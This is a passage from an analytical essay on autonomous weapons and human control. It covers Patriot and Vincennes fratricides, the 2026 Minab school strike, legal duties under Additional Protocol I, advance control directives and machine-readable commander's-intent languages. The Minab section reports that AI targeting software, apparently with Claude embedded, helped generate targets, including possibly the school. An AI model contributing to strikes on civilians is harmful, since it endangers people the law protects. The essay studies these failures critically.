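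Some scholars think Perrow was too pessimistic. They point to examples such as aircraft carriers, whose crews run dangerous and complicated operations for years with few serious accidents. The crews do this by practising constantly and letting junior people halt operations, but a weapon without a link can't rely on either safeguard. Scharre adds that an enemy will look for a weapon's weaknesses, whereas everyone at a power plant wants it to run safely.

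Patriot had two such accidents during the invasion of Iraq. On 24 March 2003, a battery classified a British Tornado aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The equipment that should have identified the plane as friendly did not work, a weakness already known from training exercises. The battery was in semi-automatic mode, but the operator accepted the classification and approved the launch, which killed both crew members.

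After that, the Army kept its Patriot batteries on standby to prevent automatic launches. On 2 April, a battery detected what looked like an incoming ballistic missile but was probably electromagnetic interference. The operator brought the battery to "ready" in case it had to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, which the operator either did not know or had forgotten, so it launched at once. The interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Investigators could not fully explain why it hit the aircraft.

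Automation bias explains the first accident well. The psychologist Hawley described such behaviour as "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation", and wrote that the crew in effect hands control to the machine. An internal Army investigation also criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question". The second accident fits Perrow's theory better. The operator did not realise that changing one setting removed the last human decision, and was not deferring to a recommendation to fire. The standby order, a precaution against automatic fire, did not prevent this.

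How bad this record was depends on whether errors are counted per engagement or per observation of a friendly aircraft. Patriot made 11 engagements in the war, and two of them, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. Army investigators called that rate unacceptable. But there were 60 batteries and coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so Patriot had millions of chances to observe a friendly plane, as the Defense Science Board pointed out. With that many chances, even a tiny error rate will cause deaths. The rate per engagement is more useful to a commander judging how far to trust a decision to fire, while the rate per observation is more useful for planning how many aircraft to send past the batteries.

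According to Scharre, the Army has since corrected the problems and changed its training. One accident occurred in each mode, which is too few to show which mode was safer. The accidents support his view that people limit the number of failures more reliably than they prevent the first one. Each accident involved one launch, and people could change how the batteries operated before the next launch.

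### The USS Vincennes

The official investigation into the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 suggests something closer to the opposite of automation bias, though the case is often cited as an early example of it. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in and around the Strait of Hormuz when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, on the Iranian coast. About seven minutes later, the ship fired two missiles at it, killing all 290 people on board.

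The ship's Aegis combat system, which combined radar data and guided its missiles, had recorded an aircraft climbing and sending a civilian identification code. Crew members nevertheless reported that it was descending towards the ship and had sent a military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The captain, who had to approve the launch, relied on their reports. The investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the system had worked as designed. The crew expected an attack, and the investigation concluded that stress and an unconscious distortion of the data might have played a major part in the incident.

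The displays made it harder to tell whether the plane was climbing. The large screens in front of the captain did not show its altitude, so someone had to read successive figures from a smaller display. By contrast, the commander of a nearby American frigate, USS Sides, judged that the same aircraft was not a threat. His different conclusion illustrates the variety that Scharre values in people, but it did not prevent the deaths because he did not control the other ship's missiles.

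The Vincennes accident shows that adding a person can catch an error but can also create one, a possibility the illustrative calculation leaves out. A supporter of autonomous weapons could reasonably argue that a machine would have read the altitude correctly. Even so, the accident does not show what an autonomous mode would have done, because its software would still have needed a rule for an aircraft that left an airfield used by both military and civilian planes, headed towards a ship in combat and did not answer warnings. A cautious rule might have saved the airliner, but a strict one could have led to the same result even with the correct altitude.

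### When two automated sides meet

Some unforeseen effects can occur without any fault. Suppose the enemy also has uncrewed boats in the strait, with orders to return fire. The navy's boat fires a warning shot at a suspected attack boat. An enemy boat nearby classifies the shot as an attack and fires back, and the navy's boat then fires on it. Both boats have operated as ordered, but within a minute the two countries have exchanged fire that neither government wanted.

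Neither navy could have found this problem by testing its own boat, because the outcome depends on rules the other keeps secret. Scharre compares the problem to stock markets, where rival firms' trading programs react to one another. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, US share prices fell by several per cent within minutes, then recovered most of the loss. A stock exchange can suspend trading when prices fall too quickly, but no one has that kind of authority over two hostile navies.

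An enemy may also provoke such an incident on purpose. A letter from Senator Gallego's office (2026) to the US Secretary of Defense warned that adversaries could manipulate hastily fielded weapons into hitting friendly troops or local civilians, to get the host country to restrict American use of its bases. A government that fears an attack with little warning also has a reason to let its own weapons respond without waiting for approval. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* points out that swarms of small drones are hard to detect and could make surprise attacks more feasible.

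Human approval slows this kind of exchange and lets people use knowledge that the system lacks. On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, doubted the warning because a first strike with only five missiles made no sense to him, and he reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the false alarm. It is unclear what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack. Petrov doubted his system's output, but the operator who approved the attack on the Tornado came from a force that had learned to trust its software.

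*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes a wargame run by the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, in which the United States and its allies faced China in a future crisis and both sides made wide use of autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. The researchers concluded that the mix of people and machines making decisions affected how a crisis developed, and that machines could be worse than people at recognising signals meant to calm it. For example, a captain may see that a ship turning away is trying to avoid a fight, but a program needs a rule to recognise this.

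A single wargame is enough to identify a way a crisis could go wrong, but not to estimate how often that would happen. The players had no real weapons, their assumptions about autonomous systems shaped the result, and the game predates the current generation of AI. But better target recognition would not remove the mechanism, because it requires only speed and two separately written sets of rules.

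### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern town of Minab. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). A Bloomberg investigation, cited in Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), found that at least 123 children were killed. The dispute concerns software used earlier, when the military decided what to hit, because the missiles did not choose their own targets.

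That software was Palantir's Maven Smart System. It combined satellite and drone images, radar signals and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, as the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* explains. It also identified the unit best placed to strike a target and proposed ways to do it. Anthropic's model Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets, according to The New York Times (2026).

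The error seems to have begun with an old record. The school building had once belonged to an adjacent naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and the US Defense Intelligence Agency still listed it as a military target. Just Security reported that satellite images showed the building became separate from the base between 2013 and 2016, with its own fence, bright paint and playgrounds. By March, Reuters (2026) had cited sources who thought outdated targeting data might be the cause.

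People had opportunities to correct the record. A letter that Senator Kaine's office (2026) released in July refers to reports that an analyst had questioned it as early as 2019. The analyst's note never reached the people choosing targets, partly because the military's systems did not share information, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays what three sources told CNN, that officials had also ignored, for the sake of "expediency", repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, although the platform used to develop targets contained alerts about it.

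Accounts of the software's part in the strike differ. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former officers and people familiar with the campaign who blamed human error. In September, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had found four contributing causes: flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. Erfan's headline and that of a French report, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, reduce these to one. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target. The same article describes AI's role in the strike as unresolved.

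The Pentagon's findings could settle some of this, but they were still unpublished on 23 October, according to EconoTimes. The American broadcaster KEYT reported that investigators gave them in April to US Central Command, which ran the campaign. An official told the station that further delay was necessary because the failures went back years and involved several layers. Bloomberg reported in October that officials intended to withhold the report until after the November elections (cited in DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*).

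On the public evidence, the outdated record and the ignored warnings are enough to explain the Minab strike. American forces have made comparable errors before. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) cites a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people and a 2021 strike there that killed ten civilians. She describes Minab as another preventable tragedy "with an AI twist".

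Software may still have made the error harder to catch. The Decoder reports that Maven, with Claude embedded in it, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, or one every 86 seconds. Enough staff could have checked each one carefully, but Bloomberg mentions staff cuts. According to Senator Kaine's letter, the school was on a preselected list of verified targets. If planners chose it well before the war, the pace explains less of the error, because they had time to look at newer images but did not.

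Human approval offered little protection if the people who gave it saw only the same outdated record. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper had earlier insisted that humans approved the strike. Both statements could be true even if no one made an effective check. In the illustrative calculation, *c* is close to zero for an approver whose only evidence contains the error, however attentive that person is. The approver needs an independent source, such as a recent photograph.

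Automation bias is a different explanation, but the published evidence does not establish it. Investigators would need to know what Maven showed the reviewers, how long the reviewers spent on the target and whether they ignored other evidence. GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* notes that people now tend to suspect AI even without evidence that anyone used it.

A person was involved in the decision to strike at Minab, on the Vincennes and in the first Patriot accident. These cases can show how human checks fail, but not how often a fully autonomous weapon would choose the wrong target. The second Patriot accident comes closest to a fully autonomous case, since the battery fired without a separate approval, but its crew was present and its false target came from a ballistic missile track, not from a search among civilian traffic. The cases also cannot show how many errors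 people catch, because investigators study disasters far more often than occasions when an operator refused a bad recommendation.

The US military may not have the records needed to compare the error rates of strikes made with and without AI targeting software. It killed a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, in an airstrike in Iraq in February 2024, and a senior official said at the time that the strikes had used AI targeting. A spokesperson has since told Airwars, a group that tracks civilian deaths, that the military cannot tell whether specific strikes relied on machine learning. Unless it starts recording this, nobody will be able to make the comparison.

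## Whether an autonomous weapon needs orders in advance

The navy's boat has no radio link during its mission, so the commander has to put any decisions he or she wants to make about the use of force into an advance order. People use the phrase "pre-programmed orders" for anything from a set of coordinates to a general statement of purpose, but a statement of purpose leaves much more to the weapon than coordinates do.

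### Three kinds of advance order

A fixed order specifies a particular target or a single trigger. A cruise missile flying to set coordinates and a sea mine that explodes when a hull passes over it both carry out fixed orders. In the strait, a fixed order might be to fire on any vessel that crosses a line between two headlands before noon.

A conditional order permits force only when several conditions hold, and usually limits the place, the time and the type of target. For example, the navy might allow its boat to fire only between 06:00 and noon, inside a marked area. The target would have to be a vessel that carries a mounted weapon, is closing on the convoy at more than 25 knots, has ignored two warnings and is at least a nautical mile from the hospital ship.

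An aim states the result and leaves the means open. A captain under mission command would expect to receive an aim such as "Keep armed attack boats out of the strait so that the convoy can pass."

Suppose three hours into the mission an unarmed speedboat leaves the shore at 30 knots, taking an injured fisherman to the hospital ship. Under the fixed order, the navy's boat fires when the speedboat crosses the line. Under the conditional order, it holds fire unless its software mistakes an oar for a gun. If the navy's boat was given an aim instead, whether it fires depends on how its software interprets "armed attack boat", a term nobody has defined.

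An hour later, the boat's cameras pick up six attack boats refuelling at a pier just outside the strait. Neither the fixed order nor the conditional order permits an attack, because the six have not crossed the line or entered the area. Given the aim, software that searched for the surest way to keep them out might sink them at the pier. That would serve the aim, but it could also kill dock workers and widen the war.

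Real orders often mix these kinds. The Harpy munition works on a conditional order that specifies only a period, an area and a radar signal. The strait commander's original order combined an aim with a constraint.

Even the description of a target is an advance order. *Targeting people* (2019), a paper by the British weapons policy group Article 36, describes how sensors and software carry out the human decision to attack, using target profiles that someone encoded earlier.

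### Why some order is unavoidable

If the commander switched the boat on without giving an order, it would still need a target profile, an area to search and a condition for stopping, which the manufacturer's defaults would supply. Whoever wrote those defaults would in effect have given the order, without having seen the strait. Fuel would impose other limits. With enough for three days, the boat could keep searching for targets for 66 hours after the six-hour mission had ended.

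In *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, US military lawyers Cherry and Johnson write that an autonomous system is "never completely human-free" because, at a minimum, a designer, an operator or a commander has to set its parameters. These can limit time, area, energy supply and targets, and rules of engagement can tighten them for a particular mission.

That shows only that some order will exist. The law of war gives the commander a reason to write it with care. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to take precautions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) bases an argument on this wording in its 2025 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*.

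The law binds people, so people must judge whether an attack is lawful. Each strike an autonomous weapon selects and carries out is an attack, and all the rules on attacks apply to it. Since nobody intervenes after activation, a person can make the legal judgement only beforehand, and the ICRC concludes that each of these attacks begins when someone activates the weapon. That person must therefore assess every strike the weapon could make, whatever might trigger it, across the whole area and period in which it operates, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes.

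Nobody could do this for an unlimited mission. The ICRC considers it possible only under strict constraints that keep the number of possible outcomes small. It would consider activating a weapon an indiscriminate attack if the user did not know whether objects other than enemy military vehicles could trigger a strike. On this reading, a commander in the strait who did not know whether a fast fishing boat would trigger the gun would break the law by switching it on, even if it hit only attack boats.

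The paper also recommends restricting these weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as warships, tanks and military radars, because the legal status of such objects is unlikely to change between activation and a strike. The strait commander's phrase "armed attack boats" covers purpose-built naval attack craft, which meet this standard, but it also covers a fishing boat with a machine gun bolted to its bow. The fishing boat does not qualify because it is a lawful target only in certain circumstances, and it may be fishing again a week later.

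The weakest step in the argument is the claim that an attack begins at activation. The ICRC acknowledges that views differ on this, and it argues for the claim partly on the grounds that a person must judge each attack and has no chance to do so after activation. Someone who doubts that a person must judge each attack has little reason to accept the conclusion.

Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that Article 57 prescribes an analysis but doesn't require a human to perform it at the moment of selecting a target, and that a machine may one day do it as well as people or better. He reads "plan or decide" as covering every level of command, including those who order autonomous weapons into battle. When states negotiated the treaty, Switzerland complained that the phrase might burden junior officers with decisions that belonged to their superiors,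 but most delegations wanted a single provision that would also cover close combat, where junior commanders may have to make such decisions.

Jensen borrows the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof's example of an F-16 pilot who flies to a target in poor weather and never sees it properly. A targeting cell that includes a lawyer reviewed the target before take-off, and the pilot relies on that review, on the aircraft's computer and on the weapon's guidance. The example shows that lawful attacks can rest on judgements that other people made earlier. It gives less support to an attack by the strait boat, because nobody has examined the particular vessel that the boat will meet at ten o'clock.

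Jensen and the ICRC both hold the people who send the weapon responsible, so both positions require a human decision in advance. They differ on how much that decision may leave unspecified. In the ICRC's view, the order needs narrow limits however good the software is, while in Jensen's view a broad order could be lawful if the weapon had proved able to apply the rules.

The weapon has to keep working as it did when the commander assessed it. The ICRC (2026) singles out weapons whose functioning can change through machine learning after activation, because users may be unable to predict what these weapons will do. If an autonomous boat changes in this way after leaving harbour, its orders may no longer suit it three hours later.

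### Devitt's advance control directive

SIPRI (2020), a peace research institute in Stockholm, observed in joint work with the ICRC that autonomy never completely removes people from decisions on force. The concern is that autonomy puts more distance in time, space and understanding between a decision and its consequences. In *Meaningful Human Command*, the philosopher and cognitive scientist Devitt (2023) proposes the advance control directive, a document meant to convey a commander's judgement across that distance.

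People cannot deliberate carefully as fast as a fast weapon acts, and their attention fades while they watch a slow one. Devitt therefore proposes that they deliberate before the mission, following the model of advance care directives in medicine, in which a person makes a decision that others act on later and that may result in death. These directives emerged in the 1970s so that patients could refuse treatments such as tube feeding or resuscitation in case they later became unable to decide.

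The directive has nine suggested entries, whose details each country would settle for itself. The examples here are for the strait mission.

| Entry | Example for the strait boat |
|---|---|
| The weapon's capabilities and weaknesses | Range, speed, sensors and gun; poor recognition in low sun |
| Operating conditions | The waves, visibility and traffic in which tests showed that it works |
| Authorised missions and parameters | A six-hour patrol, a marked area and permitted targets |
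| Governing rules | The law of war and the rules of engagement |
| The commander's goals, values and attitude to risk | The navy can afford to lose the boat to avoid hitting a fishing boat |
| Lines of responsibility | The manufacturer for the functions it designed; the commander for what the directive authorises |
| Safety procedures | A lock on the gun at noon |
| Damage and recovery | What happens if the engine fails in enemy waters |
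| Records | Sensor data and a log of each action, for review afterwards |

A team prepares the directive. Its members include the commander, legal advisers and specialists in simulation, decision-making, the technology and military operations. They simulate many versions of the mission at a speed people can follow. Six quiet hours in the strait might take a few minutes, while a defence against incoming missiles would run in slow motion. The team uses the results to set the weapon's options and the conditions that trigger each one.

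The directive also has to cover inaction. Devitt asks whether an autonomous vessel should help civilians on a stranded ship if doing so might reveal its position. The strait team would need to know in advance whether to help a sinking fishing boat.

The commander in charge of preparing the directive signs it and needs to know the weapon thoroughly. Devitt suggests that, as a general rule, the next commander up should understand the directive for every autonomous capability under their command and accept ultimate responsibility for its use.

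For the directive to be valid, the commander who signs it must have autonomy, knowledge and capability. Coercion, manipulation or automation bias would undermine the commander's autonomy. The commander must also know all the relevant facts about this weapon and this deployment, so a signature would not be enough if the briefing had left out the boat's trouble with low sun. In medicine, a directive carries more legal weight after sustained conversations with experts than after a single talk, and Devitt thinks people will judge military preparation in a similar way. Finally, the commander must be able to reason about probabilities and hypothetical situations, and must know what makes the weapon halt.

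This would improve on a commander pressing "start" with only a vague idea of what may follow. It would provide a named person, a record of what that person knew and a standard for judging the result. But the medical precedent gives reason for caution. Devitt reports that advance care directives have helped some patients, including people with dementia, but also cites extensive evidence that they fail to affect the outcomes that matter. Conditions change quickly near the end of life, and few conversations are detailed enough to cover what actually happens. Devitt answers that designers can limit a machine's functions, which nobody can do with an illness, so planning may work for some machines.

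Another gap in the comparison is that a patient signs only for their own body, while a commander signs for attacks that could harm the fishermen in the strait, who have signed nothing. Devitt considers a related objection, that commanders put themselves at no risk by signing, and replies that they face legal responsibility and moral injury, the lasting distress of having caused wrongful harm. Those risks give commanders a reason to take the directive seriously, but they do not replace the fishermen's consent. Although a directive can establish who is responsible for an attack, the attack's lawfulness still depends on the rules that protect the fishermen.

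Under the method Devitt proposes, a directive should explain why a particular use of a weapon is justified, if it is. Devitt does not claim that the directive itself justifies the weapon, and leaves the method's legal form to lawyers.

### Approval at the last step

In *Synthesized Command & Control*, published by Breaking Defense in May 2026, Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University reject the idea that the navy could do without most advance orders if a working link let an operator approve each shot. By the time a person receives a request to approve a strike, they argue, software may already have positioned forces and ranked targets in ways that leave the person little choice.

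In the strait, the software might spend two hours moving the boat to the northern end because most of the traffic is there. A suspected attack boat then appears in the south, close to the hospital ship. The operator makes the final decision, but can only approve a long shot past the hospital ship or let the vessel reach the convoy. If the software had kept the boat in the middle, the operator would have had better options, because the boat could have blocked the channel or given a warning at close range.

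Approving every intermediate step would restore those options but lose the speed that makes the software attractive. Annett and Giordano therefore want developers to build the commander's intent into the software beforehand, through constraints and weightings that apply to every step.

In September 2025, Annett and Giordano (2025) had put more weight on approval. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* called for "immediate human evaluation and approval" when a system designates or engages a target, and accepted some delay for the sake of better discernment. Commanders would also set the mission's parameters and ethical boundaries in advance.

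The 2025 arrangement is better where a link exists. Annett and Giordano are right that a late check is weak when it is the only check, but an operator who sees the hospital ship behind the target can still refuse the shot. Early guidance makes such a choice less likely to arise, and late approval catches some of the remaining errors. Without a link, the strait commander has only the early guidance.

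### What an order cannot foresee

The Prussian field marshal Helmuth von Moltke wrote that no plan of operations reaches with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. Devitt quotes him and gives the battle of Goose Green, in the Falklands War of 1982, as an example. The attacking British forces relied on a detailed plan divided into phases instead of on mission orders, which nearly led to disaster.

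A conditional order for the strait has the same weakness. If the planners list ten yes-or-no facts that might matter, such as whether a vessel is armed, answers warnings or is near the hospital ship, there are 1,024 possible combinations. These are manageable, because one rule can cover hundreds of them and a simulation can run them all. But the order does not account for an eleventh fact that nobody listed, such as that a fishing boat is speeding towards the convoy because an attack boat is chasing it.

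Adding more conditions also brings back the detailed orders that mission command was meant to avoid. Devitt partly accepts this and expects orders for machines to be more analytical than orders for people, with many more options and authorised paths.

Cherry and Johnson compare an autonomous system to a Marine platoon that knows its commander's intent, because both can choose how to carry out a mission within limits set beforehand. The comparison is fair while the order fits the situation. When it doesn't, the Marines can draw on shared training and experience, and may rightly depart from the order. If the convoy turned back after two hours, a lieutenant would see little reason to keep shooting at boats in an empty strait, but the navy's autonomous boat would continue until noon unless someone had foreseen the change and given the boat a way to detect it.

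Devitt points out that an autonomous system cannot change its mind about the agreement or deviate from an authorised set of actions. This makes it easier to hold the commander responsible, but also rules out the departures from orders that mission command relies on.

The ICRC argues on legal grounds that advance instructions are not sufficient precautions on their own, because attackers must keep doing everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* likewise argues that human input in earlier phases cannot replace the user's control during a specific attack. In a 2026 monograph for the US Army War College Press, Deveraux takes nearly the opposite view and urges the Pentagon not to fixate on what an operator can do after activation.

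Jensen replies that nobody can call back a missile or an artillery shell after firing it. He thinks the duty to cancel lasts until the launch, and that an autonomous weapon must be able to cancel its attack based on outside evidence or its own sensors. The comparison with a shell becomes less convincing as the delay grows, because a shell usually lands within a minute or two, while the strait order has to hold for six hours.

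The navy could also argue that a person cannot feasibly cancel an attack without a communications link. But attackers must also take feasible precautions when choosing their weapons. A commander who sent a boat that nobody could recall, when a crewed patrol vessel was available, helped create the problem.

### Judgement under fire

Ramos, writing in October 2026, thinks that no order or software could prepare a weapon for close ground combat, where people must judge what others intend, often from very little. A figure in a second-storey window might be hanging out washing or getting ready to shoot. Ramos argues that software compares pixels with learned patterns and produces probabilities, without understanding the scene. In his words, "AI computes; it does not judge." He rejects the view, which he associates with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, that more data and computing power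 will overcome this limitation.

His objection depends on the setting. Besides the open ocean, he says autonomous weapons may also work at high altitude and in structured airspace, because there is little clutter and objects behave more predictably. An advance order can be short in such places because few things could trigger it by mistake.

Ramos's account of software fits current general-purpose models less well than it fits programs that only label objects. The general-purpose models can also reason in words about what the people in a picture may be doing. This weakens his claim that machines are structurally incapable of the task, but it does not show that they can do it reliably against an enemy who is trying to fool them.

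His own mistaken order to fire in Afghanistan also complicates his argument, because he used his judgement and it failed. He was able to tell his commander at once afterwards that the decision and the responsibility were his.

Heller (2023) objects to this style of argument, saying that critics of autonomous weapons measure them against an idealised soldier who perceives accurately and reasons well, when real soldiers are often tired, frightened and mistaken. Jensen would therefore judge a weapon by the best possible application of the law, even if a machine achieves it, rather than by the best that humans can manage. In a reply to Heller, Bo (2025) disputes both the "Humans vs. AWS" contest and the claim that the weapons will reach unprecedented accuracy.

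Heller is right that human judgement is a poor standard if nobody asks how often it fails, but a weapon that made fewer errors would still need orders. If the strait boat could recognise attack boats twice as well as any sailor, someone would still have to tell it whose boats to stop, in which waters, and when to cease. Accuracy helps the boat find the targets a commander has in mind, but the commander has to supply the war aims and the limits.

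### Which order fits which setting

A fixed order suits a target that someone has examined and that will not change before the weapon arrives, such as a radar station on a hill. A simple trigger is also acceptable where nothing civilian can set it off. Civilians can set off mines, which the ICRC describes as unsophisticated autonomous weapons whose less restricted use had unacceptable humanitarian consequences. States later agreed to specific bans and restrictions on them.

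Conditional orders suit moving targets that are military by nature, in places with few civilians, and much current practice fits this description. According to the ICRC, militaries generally use autonomous weapons only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where civilians are absent or kept out, and almost always with an operator who can intervene. The ICRC (2022) wants binding limits on targets, duration, area and scale, along with effective supervision and the ability to switch the weapon off.

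Giving an autonomous weapon only an aim works for tasks in which a mistake does little harm, such as choosing where to patrol. An aim alone is a poor basis for letting it kill, because the weapon may choose a method that the commander never considered and would have forbidden.

The strait boat needs both an aim and a conditional order. The aim can guide its movements, letting it shadow a suspicious vessel, broadcast a warning or place itself between that vessel and the convoy. The conditional order should govern the gun, and the boat should not be permitted to fire in any case the conditions do not cover. This would protect the speedboat with the injured fisherman and stop the strait boat from attacking the pier.

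It would also let some attackers through. A crew that kept below 25 knots and hid its machine gun under a tarpaulin would not meet the speed condition and would appear unarmed, so the boat would hold its fire even as the crew neared the convoy. Loosening the conditions would let the boat fire on that crew but would also endanger every fishing boat that behaved the same way. Cherry and Johnson, who defend the lawful use of autonomous weapons, hold that a commander may not use one if a human-controlled alternative would achieve the objective with less harm to civilians and without undue risk to friendly forces. If a crewed patrol vessel could do that in the strait, the commander would have to send it instead.

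## Writing intent as a structured order

A commander can write the strait boat's aim and conditional order as a structured order, which has defined fields and a fixed grammar. The boat's software can then read a target type, an area or a time from a known place in the order. Military researchers have worked on such formats since the late 1990s, at first to connect headquarters computers with training simulations. They have had more success encoding tasks than encoding the reasons for them.

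### A grammar for commander's intent

Hieb and Schade (2007) observed that several decision models included command intent but that no method of modelling it was well established. They wanted orders to be unambiguous enough for automatic processing and expressive enough to convey a commander's goals, which is hard to do at the same time.

A year later, Per Gustavsson, Michael Hieb and colleagues proposed a rule for intent in a conference paper, *Machine Interpretable Representation of Commander's Intent*. McDermott and Folds (2024), in *Use of STPA for Analyzing Information Flows in Distributed Autonomous Systems*, give the rule as follows:

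> CI → (Expanded Purpose) (Key Tasks) [End State] (Expressives)

Linguists use this kind of rule to state that a sentence consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase. CI stands for commander's intent, and the arrow means "consists of". The first three parts come from US Army doctrine, where the expanded purpose concerns the larger operation beyond the immediate task. The researchers added expressives, which describe the commander's style, such as a willingness to take risks.

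*An Operational Decision Support Model using BML* (Gustavsson, 2009) illustrates the rule with an invented operation in Sweden. The commander wants Skavsta airport to be open to friendly aircraft and out of reach of direct fire, surface-to-air missiles and mortars. Gustavsson encodes this end state as three reports that should be true at a set time: the airport is operational, the aircraft there are operational, and there is no report of mortar fire at the airport. Software can compare these with the real reports that arrive during the operation.

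The encoded version is weaker than the prose. The commander wanted mortars to be unable to affect the airport, but the third line requires only that nobody reports mortar fire. That requirement would be met even if an enemy company with mortars in range were waiting for a transport plane to land. The three lines also omit direct fire and missiles. Gustavsson may have shortened the example to fit a slide, but a tired staff officer could easily make the same omission.

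The next step is to choose an action. Gustavsson lists ways to suppress the mortars, with an illustrative chance of success for each:

| Action against the enemy company | Mechanised infantry company | Two Gripen fighters |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy it | 60% | 90% |
| Disrupt it | 60% | 20% |
| Divert it | 40% | 10% |

Software that considered only these numbers would send the fighters to destroy the enemy. But suppose the commander's expressives include "use of power and force: low". Doctrine ranks disrupting and diverting as less violent than destroying, so the best remaining choice is to disrupt the enemy with infantry, which lowers the chance of success from 90% to 60%. The rule doesn't specify whether "low" forbids destroying the enemy or only counts against it, and this would matter a great deal if the less violent options were likely to fail.

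Gustavsson's other expressives include diplomacy, ethics, norms, creativity and unorthodox behaviour. They are harder to use than the level of force, because doctrine does not rank actions by creativity, and software has no scale on which to compare actions with an entry such as "ethics: high".

A later De Montfort University thesis, *Modelling, Formalising, and Implementing Intent in Command and Control Systems*, reports demonstrations in which command systems and simulators could represent, exchange, display and execute intent. This is good evidence that intent in this form can pass between computers, but the demonstrations do not show whether the receiving unit then does what its commander would have wanted.

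### Battle Management Language and C2SIM

The 2008 rule belongs to a family of command languages that began with Battle Management Language (BML). According to *Developing a Coalition Battle Management Language to facilitate Interoperability*, the US Army's modelling and simulation office started BML and published a standard in 1999. BML sorted the terms of military doctrine under who, what, when, where and why so that command systems and simulations could exchange orders. Its developers hoped it would become a "digitized commander's intent".

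In one of Gustavsson's examples, a mechanised brigade (who) attacks (what) on order (when) in its zone (where) to fix an enemy regiment, or stop it from moving elsewhere (why). A second brigade attacks to break through another regiment, and an armoured brigade follows to seize an objective. An officer can see that the first attack is probably meant to stop one regiment from helping the other, and that it becomes less important once the breakthrough succeeds. The "why" field contains only "fix", so software would have to infer the rest from the other orders or find it in a separate rule.

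BML later grew into a coalition version, C-BML, which Blais, Diallo and colleagues describe as a language for exchanging plans, orders and reports between command systems, simulations and robots. Robots make this harder because, while a battalion can receive a task as a single doctrinal term and work out the details itself, a robot without planning software needs that term broken down into steps it can carry out.

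The Simulation Interoperability Standards Organization approved the first part of C-BML in 2014. In 2020 it approved the current standard, C2SIM, which replaced both C-BML and a separate format for describing the starting situation in a simulation. NATO research groups have used C2SIM to connect different countries' command systems and simulators, and some researchers have proposed an extension for autonomous systems. C2SIM is used mainly for training, planning and rehearsal, so there is more evidence that it can move orders between computers than that it can direct armed machines.

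### RECITAL and the transfer of authority

An order also has to establish who may make which decisions. RECITAL, short for Rules of Engagement, Commander's Intent and Transfer of Authority Language, is meant to combine the three kinds of information in its name in one information model. In *Construal level theory in the design of informational systems*, McDermott and Folds (2022) argue that control systems commonly fail because these three kinds of information reach people separately.

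An office example illustrates the problem. A chief executive tells the human resources director to hire a data executive within two months, and to bring three candidates for review within 30 days. The purpose is to make the company more competitive. The deadlines express urgency, and the request to review the candidates keeps the final choice with the chief executive. The order omits the company's hiring rules because the human resources department keeps them. The director knows where to find them, but a machine would need an explicit link to them.

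Authority can pass from a person to a machine and back. When a driver chooses a route in the navigation app Waze and presses start, the app takes over managing the route. If it detects an accident ahead, it can offer a new route and return the choice to the driver. McDermott and Folds expect a person to initiate each transfer for the foreseeable future.

Their 2024 slides list what the two sides may need to communicate during a transfer. Intent is usually available, but it is subjective and high-level. The rules are often stored elsewhere, and the plan may need to change in near-real time. The receiver's capabilities and limitations are part of its design or training and are generally inaccessible. This last problem may be the most serious for the strait boat, because a commander can look up the gun's range in a manual but may have no list of the fishing boats that the software mistakes for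 attack boats.

McDermott and Folds worked through an invented mine-clearing mission in the Strait of Hormuz. A drone belonging to USS Coronado develops a fault, so the ship's crew borrows an experimental drone from another ship. A prototype display presents the mission at six levels of detail, from a two-sentence summary to full technical logs. According to the summary, the borrowed drone will destroy shallow mines and stay out of Iran's no-fly zone.

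An operator who stopped at level three would not have known that Coronado's own drone would have to break the rules of engagement to search one corner of the search area. The rules, given at level four, forbid drone reconnaissance below 10,000 feet within ten nautical miles of the Iranian coast. According to level five, the drone must fly no higher than 2,000 feet to detect mines, and the corner is about nine and a half nautical miles from an Iranian island.

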